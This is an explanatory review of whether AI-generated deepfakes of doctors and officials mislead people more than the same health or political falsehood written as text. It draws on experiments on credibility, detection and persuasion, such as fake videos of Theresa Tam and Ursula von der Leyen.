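# Does synthetic media change health behaviour more than text misinformation does?

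## The claim and what would test it

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about illness, vaccines, medicines or diet, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. It can be a written post, a captioned photograph, a recording or a video. In recent years it has also included synthetic media, which are video, audio or images that artificial intelligence (AI) has made or altered. Many people who work in public health fear that a realistic fake of a doctor will change what people do about their health more than the same falsehood in writing would. This is a comparative claim about cause and effect, so evidence that such fakes exist, or that some people fall for them, does not settle it.

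### One claim in two forms

In January 2022 NewsWars, a website that the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones runs, published an article headed "Embalmers finding 'strange clots' in jabbed people". An Alabama embalmer, Richard Hirschman, described pulling long, white, fibrous clots out of bodies and said his gut told him that the COVID-19 vaccine was the cause. For the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Ferdowsi (2022), in *No clear evidence that COVID vaccines are responsible for strange blood clots*, looked for support and found none. COVID-19 itself causes clots, embalmers had noticed the same thing in unvaccinated bodies, and an embalmer usually has no way of knowing who had the vaccine, because the death certificate does not record it. (One vaccine, Johnson & Johnson's, does carry a clotting risk, but a very rare one: 57 confirmed reports in more than 18.2 million American doses.)

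Three years later, in 2025, a video spread on Instagram in which Dr. Theresa Tam, then Canada's chief public health officer, appears to repeat the claim, warning that rubbery clots like long white worms have turned up in the bodies of vaccinated people. According to Williams (2025), in *Deepfake video spouting COVID vaccine lies is a product plug*, the footage seems to come from a real television interview in March 2021, in which Tam said that the vaccines were very effective at preventing serious illness. Longer versions of the fake also recommend a preparation that supposedly dissolves the clots.

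A similar video circulated in South Africa that June. SAnews' *CAPRISA condemns fake COVID-19 vaccine video* (2025) describes a fake interview in which a presenter from the national broadcaster questions Salim Abdool Karim, who directs a well-known AIDS research centre, and Abdool Karim appears to say that the vaccine is killing people. This video was also an advertisement. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the seller had previously used another deepfake of him and, before that, a still picture of him on posters for the same fake cure.

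The article and the videos differ in too many ways for a useful comparison of the harm each did. An embalmer speaks in the article and a national health official in the videos. They appeared three years apart, to different audiences, and only the videos promoted something for sale. The South African video post also had a written caption. News Verifier Africa's *Are Rubber-like Clots Causing Heart Attacks and Sudden Deaths* reproduces the caption, which stated the whole claim, including a count of 24 bodies with clots in every 35 autopsies. The caption might therefore have persuaded people who never listened to the video.

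One reason to expect fake video to change health behaviour more than text is that it can show a speaker viewers already trust. Malkoç, in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026), describes "embodied authority transfer", in which a known physician's face, voice and eye contact set off a trust that viewers do not stop to examine, and the fake attaches that trust to words the physician never spoke. Another reason is what communication researchers call the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people trust sound and moving pictures more than text because they resemble the world more closely.

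The two reasons are easy to confuse, but they are distinct, because a written post can also borrow Dr Tam's authority by attributing the quotation to her. If that post changes behaviour as much as the video does, the borrowed name matters and the moving face adds nothing. Video may also have less effect than text, because a flat voice or lips that lag behind the words can reveal that it is fake.

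### From reach to uptake

The Tam video can keep someone from getting vaccinated only if five things happen. The person must see it; reach is the number of people who do. They must find it authentic or accurate, which researchers call credibility. They must come away with a misperception, a false belief about the vaccine itself. The misperception must lower their intention to get vaccinated, meaning what they say they will do. Finally, the lower intention must reduce uptake, the doses people actually receive.

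Success at one of these links, such as reach, does not guarantee success at the next. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking outlet Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts that publish AI-generated health advice and have a combined 81.5 million followers. One of their videos, in which an invented doctor recommends fruits that "starve" cancer cells, had a little over 19,000 views. Follower counts measure how many people could see a post and view counts measure how many may have seen it, but neither measures how many viewers believed it.

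Many studies measure a video's credibility but not the misperceptions it leaves. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, argue for measuring both. Credibility is a viewer's quick judgment of whether the video seems authentic, while a misperception is a false belief about the world that the viewer holds afterwards. Either can occur without the other. A viewer may accept that Tam really gave the interview and think she is wrong. Another may suspect a fake and still, weeks later, half-remember something about clots. Psychologists call the second pattern a sleeper effect, in which people forget their reason for discounting a message sooner than they forget the message. A video can therefore have later effects without seeming credible, though its effects usually depend on credibility.

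Belief in a claim is only one of the things that shape a person's intention. The standard account is the theory of planned behaviour, which Schmid and colleagues (2023) use in *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation* to sort the outcomes of experiments. On this theory, intention is the best predictor of what people do, and it depends on three things: their attitude to the act, their sense of what people who matter to them do and expect, and how easy they think the act would be. The clot story mainly affects attitude. Someone who believes it may still get vaccinated because her family all have, or because she fears the disease more. The story may also change nothing because she had already decided against the vaccine.

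Intentions are what people say in a questionnaire that they would do. Schmid and colleagues describe an experiment that asked adults whether they would get a fictitious vaccine for a fictitious child. The answers are useful, but vaccinating a real child also involves a clinic's opening hours and perhaps a school that requires the dose. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of how beliefs lead to acts, describes the whole sequence in terms of probability, since a belief may lead to attitudes and intentions or may be unconnected to them. For this reason, the American Psychological Association, in its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), asks readers to check whether a study of impact measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

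For the claim to hold, video must also have a larger effect than text at each step from credibility to misperception to behaviour. People could find video more credible than text and still form the same misperception, if readers absorb the claim as well as viewers do.

### Kinds of fake

A deepfake is synthetic video or audio in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. The Tam and Abdool Karim clips are deepfakes. The fruit-recommending doctor on Facebook is synthetic media but not a deepfake in this sense, because there is no evidence that he exists. This matters for the argument about authority, because an invented doctor has no reputation to make a claim credible, as Tam does, and has to rely on looking like a doctor.

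A cheap fake is a misleading video or recording made with ordinary editing, such as cutting, splicing or slowing. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* gives the example of footage of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. An out-of-context video is genuine footage with a false caption or setting. For example, an Instagram reel of April 2023, which PolitiFact rated false, tied real, unaltered clips of people collapsing on air to COVID-19 vaccines.

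Researchers differ on whether relabelled footage counts as a "cheap fake". Paris and Donovan, who coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), included it, while Weikmann and colleagues treat it as a separate category. The narrower usage is better for experiments, because editing a clip can put the false claim into the soundtrack, which miscaptioning can't do.

All of these forms can be ranked by how many senses the message engages, which researchers call modal richness, and by how sophisticated the manipulation is.

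| Form of the clot claim | What is false | Senses engaged | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written post | The words | Sight, through reading | None needed |
| Out-of-context video | The caption or setting | Sight and hearing | Lowest |
| Cheap fake video | The editing | Sight and hearing | Low |
| Deepfake audio | The voice | Hearing | High |
| Deepfake video | The voice and face | Sight and hearing | High |

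Technical sophistication and sensory richness vary independently. A cloned voice message is technically advanced but is only audio, while a miscaptioned clip has full sound and picture but takes no technical skill to make. If a deepfake video changes health behaviour more than a written post does, the cause could therefore be the richness of video in general, which long predates deepfakes, or what AI adds to it.

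### Three comparisons

Experiments on fakes differ above all in what they compare the fake with.

The simplest design shows one group the fake and another group either nothing or something unrelated. The trials that Schmid and colleagues reviewed all have a baseline like this; in some, the comparison group read an irrelevant message, for instance about baseball. This design tests whether exposure to the falsehood has any effect, but it can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the format. If the Tam video raises belief in the clots compared with no video, the written claim might have raised it by just as much.

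An experiment can isolate the effect of video by giving a comparison group the same false claim in writing. Any effect the video has beyond that of the text can then be attributed to the format. The two versions must make the same assertions, at similar length, and attribute them to the same person. If one group watches Dr Tam and the other reads an anonymous post, any difference between the groups could be due to the speaker as well as the format. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experimental literature, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) strongly recommend including a text comparison group, which many deepfake studies lack.

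Comparing a deepfake with a cheap fake, such as a spliced interview, tests the effect of AI specifically. Both are videos that carry the false claim, so a difference in their effects reflects the more sophisticated manipulation. If a spliced interview works as well as a generated one, deceivers did not need AI to get the effect, though it may still save them time and money.

Weikmann and colleagues used the fuller design on a political topic. They prepared four versions of an interview clip of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The first was authentic, with an accurate caption. The second kept the footage but added a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The third spliced in her voice from other interviews to support the claim, and the fourth was a deepfake in which she explicitly stated a preference for Christian refugees. Each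 of 802 Austrian adults saw one version. The experiment had no text-only group, so it can compare kinds of video with one another but not video with text. Even this careful design does not hold everything else constant, because von der Leyen's spoken words differ between versions.

To test the fear about health directly, an experimenter would show the clot claim to three large groups, one as text, one as a cheap fake and one as a deepfake, and show a fourth group nothing. The experimenter would then ask participants about their beliefs and intentions, and months later check who had been to the clinic. The last step is ethically difficult because researchers who mislead people about a vaccine have to correct the falsehood as soon as possible, and the correction itself may change what participants do.

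### Reading the numbers

Random assignment means that each person is assigned by chance to see one version or another. Without it, comparisons can easily mislead, because people who come across anti-vaccine videos in daily life may have distrusted vaccines already, and the videos may not be the cause of lower uptake among them. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* defines causation as the difference between a world that contains the cause and a world identical except for its absence. Nobody can observe both worlds for one person. But if enough people are assigned at random, the groups are alike on average before they see anything, so one group's behaviour can be used to estimate how the other would have behaved had it seen the other version.

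An invented experiment shows how to read the results. Researchers randomly assign 1,500 people to three groups of 500. Afterwards, 70% of those who saw nothing intend to get vaccinated, compared with 64% of those who read the clot claim and 62% of those who watched it as a deepfake. The deepfake group is 8 percentage points below the group that saw nothing (70 minus 62). News reports may instead give the relative drop, which is larger at about 11%, because 8 is about 11% of 70. The claim accounts for 6 of the 8 points when read as text, and the deepfake format accounts for the other 2.

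Other samples of 500 would have given somewhat different figures, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. The interval for the deepfake compared with nothing runs from about 2 to 14 points, so some harm is fairly clear. The interval for the deepfake's extra harm compared with text runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the deepfake may have lowered intention by as much as 8 points more than the text did, or by as much as 4 points less. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not show that video does more harm than text, or that the two are equal. Narrowing it to 2 points on each side would take nearly 4,500 people in each group.

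Studies usually measure belief with ratings rather than percentages, and their scales differ. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) to get a standardised effect called Cohen's d. Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, the text group gives the statement "the vaccine causes strange clots" an average rating of 3.0, the deepfake group gives it 3.4, and the standard deviation is 2. The effect is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the deepfake group would score above the text group's average, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. The 95% interval around the effect runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.32, which excludes zero. Answers from the same 1,500 people could therefore show that video shifts belief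 more than text does, but leave open whether it shifts intention more.

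## Whether false video and audio are believed more than false text

Most experiments that compare false video with false text concern politicians rather than doctors. They are still relevant to the Tam video, because the fear that people trust a recording of a statement more than a report of it applies to any subject.

### Reasons to expect a difference, or none

The usual reason for expecting video to be more convincing than text is the realism heuristic. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, connect it with the assumption that a recording has a direct relationship to whatever was in front of the camera. A written quotation lacks that relationship because anyone can type one. The heuristic predicts that more people will believe a false statement on video than in writing, provided that nothing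 in the picture or sound seems wrong.

People also treat a recording as proof, which makes it harder to deny. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, studied the "liar's dividend", the support that politicians gain by falsely calling a real scandal fake. People believed these claims less when the scandal was on video than when it was reported in writing. They would presumably also doubt an honest denial, such as a health official saying that she never gave an interview that thousands of people had watched in a fake video.

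Another factor is vividness, or how lifelike an impression a message leaves. Groh and colleagues cite research in which videos of events, especially injustices, drew more anger and sympathy than written descriptions of the same events.

Visible flaws make a fake less credible. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) recorded a seven-minute lesson on viruses, including measles and Zika, and made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. They showed one version to each of 365 American adults. The original got an average credibility rating of 6.18 out of 7 and the fully synthetic version 5.64, a standardised effect of about 0.5. Changing only the face or only the voice made no significant difference. Of the people who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% thought it had been digitally altered, but so did 14% of those who saw the original.

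The lesson was accurate in every version, and all the groups learned about the same amount from it, even though the flaws made it less credible to viewers. If false lessons work the same way, a viewer could distrust a fake and still learn what it claims.

Video may also get less careful thought than text. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review of research on short health videos, mentions earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text. It suggests that this is because readers have to keep picturing what they read, while viewers take in images more or less automatically. Less effort could help a false claim if viewers raise fewer objections, but not if it leaves them with a shallower impression. Some memory research fits the second possibility. Ching and colleagues cite experiments in which doctored photographs were no better than written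 stories at making people remember events that never happened. The experimenters reasoned that the stories had made people process the falsehood more deeply.

Viewers can also doubt a clip because of what the speaker says in it. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found a deepfake of a Dutch politician less credible than the real video it was based on. Some mentioned unnatural mouth movements, and others thought the speech itself was unrealistic. Tam had publicly vouched for the vaccines, so a false warning from her against them invites the same doubt whether it appears in a clip or a written quotation. If most people find a claim absurd, few will believe it in any format, so the format can make little difference.

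### Genuine video against a transcript

In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg, Adam Berinsky, Ben Tappin and David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured what video adds to text without using fakes, in two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, the first experiment used 48 political advertisements from an archive. Each participant went through several rounds of watching an advertisement, reading a transcript of one or getting no information. They then said whether the message seemed believable, whether they agreed with its main point, whether the subject mattered to them personally and whether they wanted to know more. The second experiment did the same with 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Both experiments therefore measured credibility separately from persuasion.

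Participants were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. Video also changed their self-reported attitudes and behaviour more than text did, but this advantage was only a third as large. Video therefore mostly added confidence that the event shown had happened. For a fake Tam interview, that would mean more confidence that Tam said the words, but not necessarily that vaccines cause clots.

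In the COVID-19 experiment, these gaps were similar for political and non-political messages and did not differ significantly by age, party or political knowledge.

MIT News reports that the difference between watching a video and reading text was about the same size as the difference between reading text and seeing nothing, which would mean that video moved people about twice as far as text did. MIT News presents the comparison as a sign that video's advantage was limited, but the advantage is small only in absolute terms, because a single message of either kind moved people very little.

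The experiment also ensured that everyone in the video and text groups received the message. Rand points out that in a real feed, a video might catch more people's attention than a paragraph, which would give it greater reach even if it persuaded each viewer no better.

### Fake scandals as video, audio and text

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested deepfakes directly. With industry partners and a professional actor, they fabricated a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the candidates. For some groups, the feed also included the scandal as a deepfake video, audio, text or a comic impersonation. Another group saw a campaign attack advertisement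 instead, and another saw only the real news.

The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The experiment was big enough to detect a large difference. If the six groups were of similar size, each had about 950 people, and the 95% interval around the difference between video and text would be about 4 or 5 points either way. The deepfake also worsened people's feelings about Warren, but not significantly more than the fake audio, the fake text or the attack advertisement.

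In a second task, the same people scrolled through eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Their success depended heavily on the content. Only 21% recognised a short fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation. The participants who knew most about politics got about five of the eight right.

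Many people also rejected real footage. Half of the Republicans believed a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president, compared with a fifth of the Democrats. Among Republicans, 81% believed a genuine clip of Trump urging precautions against COVID-19, compared with only 58% of Democrats. Evidently, putting accurate health advice on video is not enough to convince viewers who distrust the speaker.

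*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study by an Irish team led by Gillian Murphy, which included several of Ching's co-authors on the review. The team asked an undergraduate with no special training to fabricate damaging stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. They then showed 443 people one of the stories, placed between true ones, as text, audio or a video with a headline and text.

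Of the people who read the fake story, 6% said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those given homemade audio or video and 25% of those shown a video that the student had made with a paid service. The effects on voting intentions were inconsistent. The better video of Harris cut participants' willingness to vote for him by 23% and the audio alone cut it by 31%, but the fakes of McDonald had no effect. With two stories and at least three formats, each combination had fewer than 75 people on average, so chance could account for much of the variation. Murphy and colleagues found that the deepfakes did not consistently have stronger effects than the text. When they asked directly which stories were false, more than three-quarters of participants identified the fake, although a third also called a true story fake.

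Sundar and colleagues did find what the realism heuristic predicts. In their experiment, which Groh and colleagues summarise, people judged three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or as audio of someone reading them aloud. The audio version had a voice but no pictures, so the video's extra credibility probably came from what people saw. However, three stories are weak evidence for a general rule.

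### Telling a fabricated speech from a real one

Groh and colleagues tested which format best helps people tell a fabricated speech from a real one. They used 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and presented each as a transcript, a silent video, a sound recording or a full video, sometimes with subtitles. They recruited 2,215 people across five experiments and preregistered their analysis plans.

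In the first experiment, 501 participants knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They correctly judged 57% of the transcripts, 64% of the silent videos, 81% of the sound recordings and 86% of the videos with sound. The result for transcripts was little better than guessing. Accuracy followed the same order among a further 41,313 people who came across the experiment online, rising from 43% for transcripts to 83% for video.

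Audio and video made people more likely to believe real speeches, as the realism heuristic predicts, but they helped people even more to spot fabricated ones. This runs against the fear that people will believe deepfakes more readily than false text.

For later experiments the researchers remade the fakes with 2023 software and replaced some of the voice actors with synthetic voices. Participants identified 83% of the remade videos with an actor's voice as fake, and 72% of those with a synthetic voice. In an experiment with 1,006 people in which all the fakes had synthetic voices, accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video. Video's lead over transcripts had shrunk from 29 points to 16. Other changes may explain part of this drop, since these participants did not know what share of the speeches was fake and got no feedback.

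People on social media are not usually looking for fakes, so Groh and colleagues also ran a version that didn't mention authenticity. They asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech and counted the answers that voiced suspicion. Participants were suspicious of 32% of the deepfake videos, 13% of the fake recordings and 7% of the fabricated transcripts, compared with 5% to 9% of the genuine speeches in each format. So even without a prompt, people doubted fake video more often than fake text, though they voiced no suspicion about two-thirds of the deepfake videos.

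### Why the results differ

Few studies have compared deepfakes with false text. Ching and colleagues searched five databases in April 2024 and found 2,004 records, of which only 22 were peer-reviewed studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Six of the 22 compared deepfakes with text or with text and a photograph. Two found the deepfakes more credible and more vivid, two found them no more credible, and two found that they created no more false memories than text did. All 22 studies measured effects straight after viewing, so they could not have detected a sleeper effect.

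The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Sundar and colleagues asked how credible a story was, Groh and colleagues asked whether a speech was fabricated, and Murphy and colleagues asked whether people remembered an event. People looking for fabrication will study the speaker's mouth and listen to the voice, so they can catch a flawed video more easily than a fabricated transcript. When people give a news story a general rating, they may go by overall impression, and footage that looks real then makes a false story more believable.

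The comparisons with text also vary in quality. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, one of the two that favoured deepfakes, one group got the text alone and the other got the text and the deepfake. The second group therefore saw the claim twice, and the repetition might have made it more credible whatever the second format was. The Irish video also came with a headline and text, so repetition might explain its higher rate of false memories.

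The choice of clip may matter more than either of these. Most of the experiments used only one fake or a handful, so their results could depend heavily on which ones they chose. In Barari and colleagues' second task, recognition ranged from 21% for the Clinton clip to 89% for Trump's resignation. When Groh and colleagues tested clips that Barari and colleagues had used, participants recognised the fakes 83% of the time, and two deepfakes of Trump 97% of the time. Groh and colleagues suggest that visual distortions or signs of satire, such as comic timing, may have given some of the clips away.

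Poor-quality deepfakes make null results especially hard to interpret. If a deepfake has noticeable flaws, they may reduce belief as much as its realism increases it, and the experimenter will see no difference from text. Ching and colleagues found that only four of the 20 experimental studies in their review reported checking the deepfake's credibility as an indicator of its quality. In the other 16, a null result could mean that deepfakes in general are no more believable than text, or only that the one tested was unconvincing.

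### What newer video changes

Nearly all of these experiments used fakes made in 2023 or earlier. The older methods usually alter real footage by swapping a face or moving the lips to fit new words. Newer systems can generate the whole scene from a written description or a single image.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared how well people recognise new deepfakes and those in two existing collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. They collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven recent systems to generate matching fakes. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged a mixture of clips from all three sets. Every clip was silent and lasted five seconds. Participants recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the existing collections but only 52.6% of the new ones. Because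 the same people judged all three sets under the same conditions, the drop is good evidence that fakes have become harder to recognise.

Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues had some ability to tell generated clips from real ones. They labelled 52.6% of the generated clips as fake, but only 24% of the matching real clips. The paper's description of 52.6% as "near chance" is too pessimistic, because participants who could not tell the difference would have labelled both kinds as fake equally often. Averaging the scores on fake and real clips gives a fairer measure, on which guessing would score 50%. The table compares these results with those of two other studies. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on silent everyday scenes, some of them about health. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) used historical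 footage, film and nature scenes.

| Clips | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ (Shykula and colleagues) | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSpeak v2 (Shykula and colleagues) | 69.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% |
| New generated speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| Everyday scenes (Xue and colleagues) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Scenes generated from text (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 64% | 53.5% |
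| Scenes generated from an image (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 79% | 64% | 71.5% |

The averages combine systems with very different detection rates. Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study recognised about 76% of the clips from one commercial generator but only 25% of those from the most convincing system. They mistook real clips for fakes about as often, so they effectively could not tell that system's clips from real footage. Some newer versions of the older methods are also convincing. In DeepSpeak v2, which alters footage of real speakers, participants caught 83% of the fakes from one lip-syncing program but only 45% of those from another. This result is probably more relevant to the Tam video, which seems to reuse a real interview.

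Other recent findings on whether people can recognise synthetic media are mixed. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that 20 reviewers recognised 60.3% of generated crisis footage, but only 52.9% of the footage from systems whose developers keep the model private. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified synthetic clips, and did best when they could use visual cues. However, they chose between two clips, which is easier than judging one on its own in a feed.

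Viewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The least accurate quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants got 45% of the clips right, slightly worse than guessing, but were on average 62% certain of their answers.

A good part of the gap between the recent scores of about 63% and the 86% that Groh and colleagues found for full video is due to missing sound, so the gap does not show that detection has collapsed. The clips in the studies by Shykula and by Xue were silent, and Groh and colleagues' participants scored only 64% on silent fakes made with much older tools. Synthetic voices have also been improving, and Groh and colleagues' results show that a better voice makes a fake harder to spot, but studies with silent clips cannot measure how much harder.

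This progress affects some of the older findings more than others. Groh and colleagues' result that people catch false video more easily than false text is the most vulnerable, because it depends on flaws that people can see or hear. With a flawless fake, that advantage would disappear. Barari and colleagues' figure of 42% for both video and text is also weaker evidence about today's fakes than about those of 2020, since a more realistic version of the video might have deceived more people. In the Irish study, people reported more false memories after the better-made video, which hints at such an effect.

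Wittenberg and colleagues' result is the least affected by flaws in the fakes, because their videos were genuine. A perfect deepfake would look and sound the same as genuine video, so their estimate is a reasonable first guess at how much the format could add. It suggests that video modestly increases belief that the speaker said the words, and increases the effect on attitudes by about a third as much. One of Groh and colleagues' experiments supports the finding about belief. They took real footage of Biden and Trump and, in half the cases, replaced the voice with an actor's. Participants who only heard the recordings attributed 55% of them to an actor, compared with 45% for those who also saw the footage. Seeing real footage made people more willing to accept the voice, including when it was false.

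The 2026 detection studies do not settle whether people believe false video and audio more than false text, because they asked people whether a clip was synthetic and did not give another group the same false claim to read. They do show that visible flaws no longer protect people as they did in the older experiments, so a null result from 2020 may not apply to a fake made now.

General distrust of video may partly replace those flaws as a reason to doubt a clip. Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study labelled more than a third of the real clips as AI-generated. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 people, those who first watched realistic AI videos were less confident in the authentic videos that followed. If people learn from experience that any video may be synthetic, the realism heuristic will weaken, and appearing on video will add less to the credibility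 of both a fake Tam and the real one.

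## Deepfakes compared with cheap fakes and miscaptioned video

Someone faking a video of Theresa Tam warning about clots could have used a false caption or splicing instead of AI. The Austrian experiment by Weikmann and colleagues is the most direct test of whether a deepfake would have worked better than either method.

### One interview, four versions

The original clip came from a May 2021 interview with Vatican News in which Ursula von der Leyen stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. All three fakes carried the false caption about Christian refugees. The cheap fake used audio spliced from her interviews with a German broadcaster. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded the false statement, and an app matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

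In the spring of 2023, participants watched one version and then used seven-point scales to rate how factually correct and authentic the post was, how accurate four false statements were, and how much integrity von der Leyen had. The table gives the averages for the three outcomes that differed between versions.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
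|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Miscaptioned | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheap fake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | about 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The paper gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, which is probably a misprint for 2.73. The 95% interval for the gap between the authentic clip and the deepfake is 0.62 to 1.48. Its midpoint, 1.05, implies a score of 2.73 for the deepfake, as do the intervals for the other two comparisons.

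The deepfake was still the least credible version on the corrected figure. It scored 0.63 standard deviations below the authentic clip, 0.39 below the miscaptioned one and 0.32 below the cheap fake. The miscaptioned clip and the cheap fake scored almost the same. Participants were wary of all four posts, since even the authentic one scored below the midpoint of the scale.

People who saw the deepfake still agreed more strongly than people who saw the authentic clip that von der Leyen wants to give preference to Christian refugees. The difference was 0.54 points (95% interval 0.05 to 1.04), a standardised effect of 0.30. The cheap fake's standardised effect was 0.44. It raised agreement by 0.24 points more than the deepfake did (interval −0.27 to 0.74). So the experiment gives no sign that AI made the claim more persuasive, and any advantage the deepfake had was probably no bigger than about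 a quarter of a point.

The miscaptioned clip had a smaller and statistically non-significant effect on this belief (0.23), possibly because people paid less attention to the caption than to the voice. When the researchers asked whether the post had contained the claim about Christian refugees, the average answer was 3.60 for the miscaptioned clip, 4.03 for the cheap fake and 4.22 for the deepfake. Hearing the politician make the claim may therefore help people notice it, but ordinary editing did this nearly as well as AI.

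None of the versions significantly changed the other three beliefs: that the EU does not clearly separate church and politics, that most EU politicians oppose admitting Muslim refugees, and that refugees from Christian countries get special benefits under EU rules. Viewers seem to have learned something false about the speaker without drawing wider conclusions. The answers on the one belief that did change may partly reflect memory of the clip, because the question closely resembled the one that checked whether people had understood the post. Weikmann and colleagues tried to limit this by putting the question late in the survey, among those about the other three beliefs.

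The deepfake also lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity by 0.52 points compared with the authentic clip, again an effect of 0.30. Neither of the other fakes lowered them significantly. But the deepfake's rating was only 0.21 points below the cheap fake's, and that difference was not significant, so these results do not show that AI caused the extra harm.

### How much a better deepfake could add

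Weikmann and colleagues call their deepfake decent but not flawless, and the imitator's voice may have made it less credible. A well-made deepfake is best compared with a genuine recording of the same words. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made that comparison with actors in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In one experiment, participants watched a fictional local official appear to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. Some saw the original performance, and others saw it with a different actor's face swapped in. Among those not warned about deepfakes, 35 of the 39 who saw the real video concluded from it that he was guilty, as did 32 of the 37 who saw the fake.

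The researchers got a similar result in 2024 with a fully generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Among people who saw no warning, 49 of 56 (88%) believed the confession in the deepfake, and 50 of 60 (83%) believed it from the real actor. These groups are small, but the results suggest that the Austrian deepfake's low credibility came from that particular deepfake, or from what it had von der Leyen say, rather than from deepfakes in general. The results don't clearly show that a convincing deepfake persuades people better than real footage of the same speech.

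AI lets the maker of a fake choose any words for the speaker. A miscaptioned clip needs existing footage that could plausibly show the false event, and a spliced interview needs the speaker to have said the right words at some point. An editor probably couldn't find enough material in Tam's real interviews to put together a warning about clots like long white worms.

Footage may also explain the mixed results in Hameleers and van der Meer's *Beyond textual disinformation* (2026). In December 2023, they showed 982 American adults made-up news articles on two topics. One claimed that a missile had brought down MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014, and the other announced an invented peace deal between the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. Each article came as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context.

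For MH370, the format made no difference to credibility. For Ukraine, people found the article with the video more credible than the text and were more willing to engage with it. The video's advantage over the AI image was smaller. Hameleers and van der Meer found that format made no difference to the emotions people reported on either topic.

Real footage of two presidents can pass as evidence of a deal between them, while it is much less clear what real footage could pass as a missile hitting an airliner that disappeared. But the war was also more current and more divisive than the lost flight, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations with only two topics. It also provides little evidence about deepfakes, because the AI material was still images.

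Other experiments have found no general advantage for video. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 people, in which misleadingly edited or recontextualised clips were no more credible than text or a still image. The clips could mislead people when other users appeared to endorse them, but users can endorse written posts too. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), neither cheap fakes nor deepfakes were more credible than the same message as text, and the deepfakes were less credible than the cheap fakes. This comparison between deepfakes and cheap fakes is weaker than the Austrian one because it appears to use results from two separate experiments.

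Researchers at the University of Amsterdam contributed to all these political experiments, including the Austrian one. The matching results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if separate teams had got them using their own materials.

### Why a doubted fake can still do damage

In Austria, the version that people trusted least still harmed the speaker's image. A larger study in *Communication Research* found the same pattern. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study, in which Michael Hameleers and three colleagues questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi sympathises with the people who stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch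 one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gives an extreme speech against immigrants.

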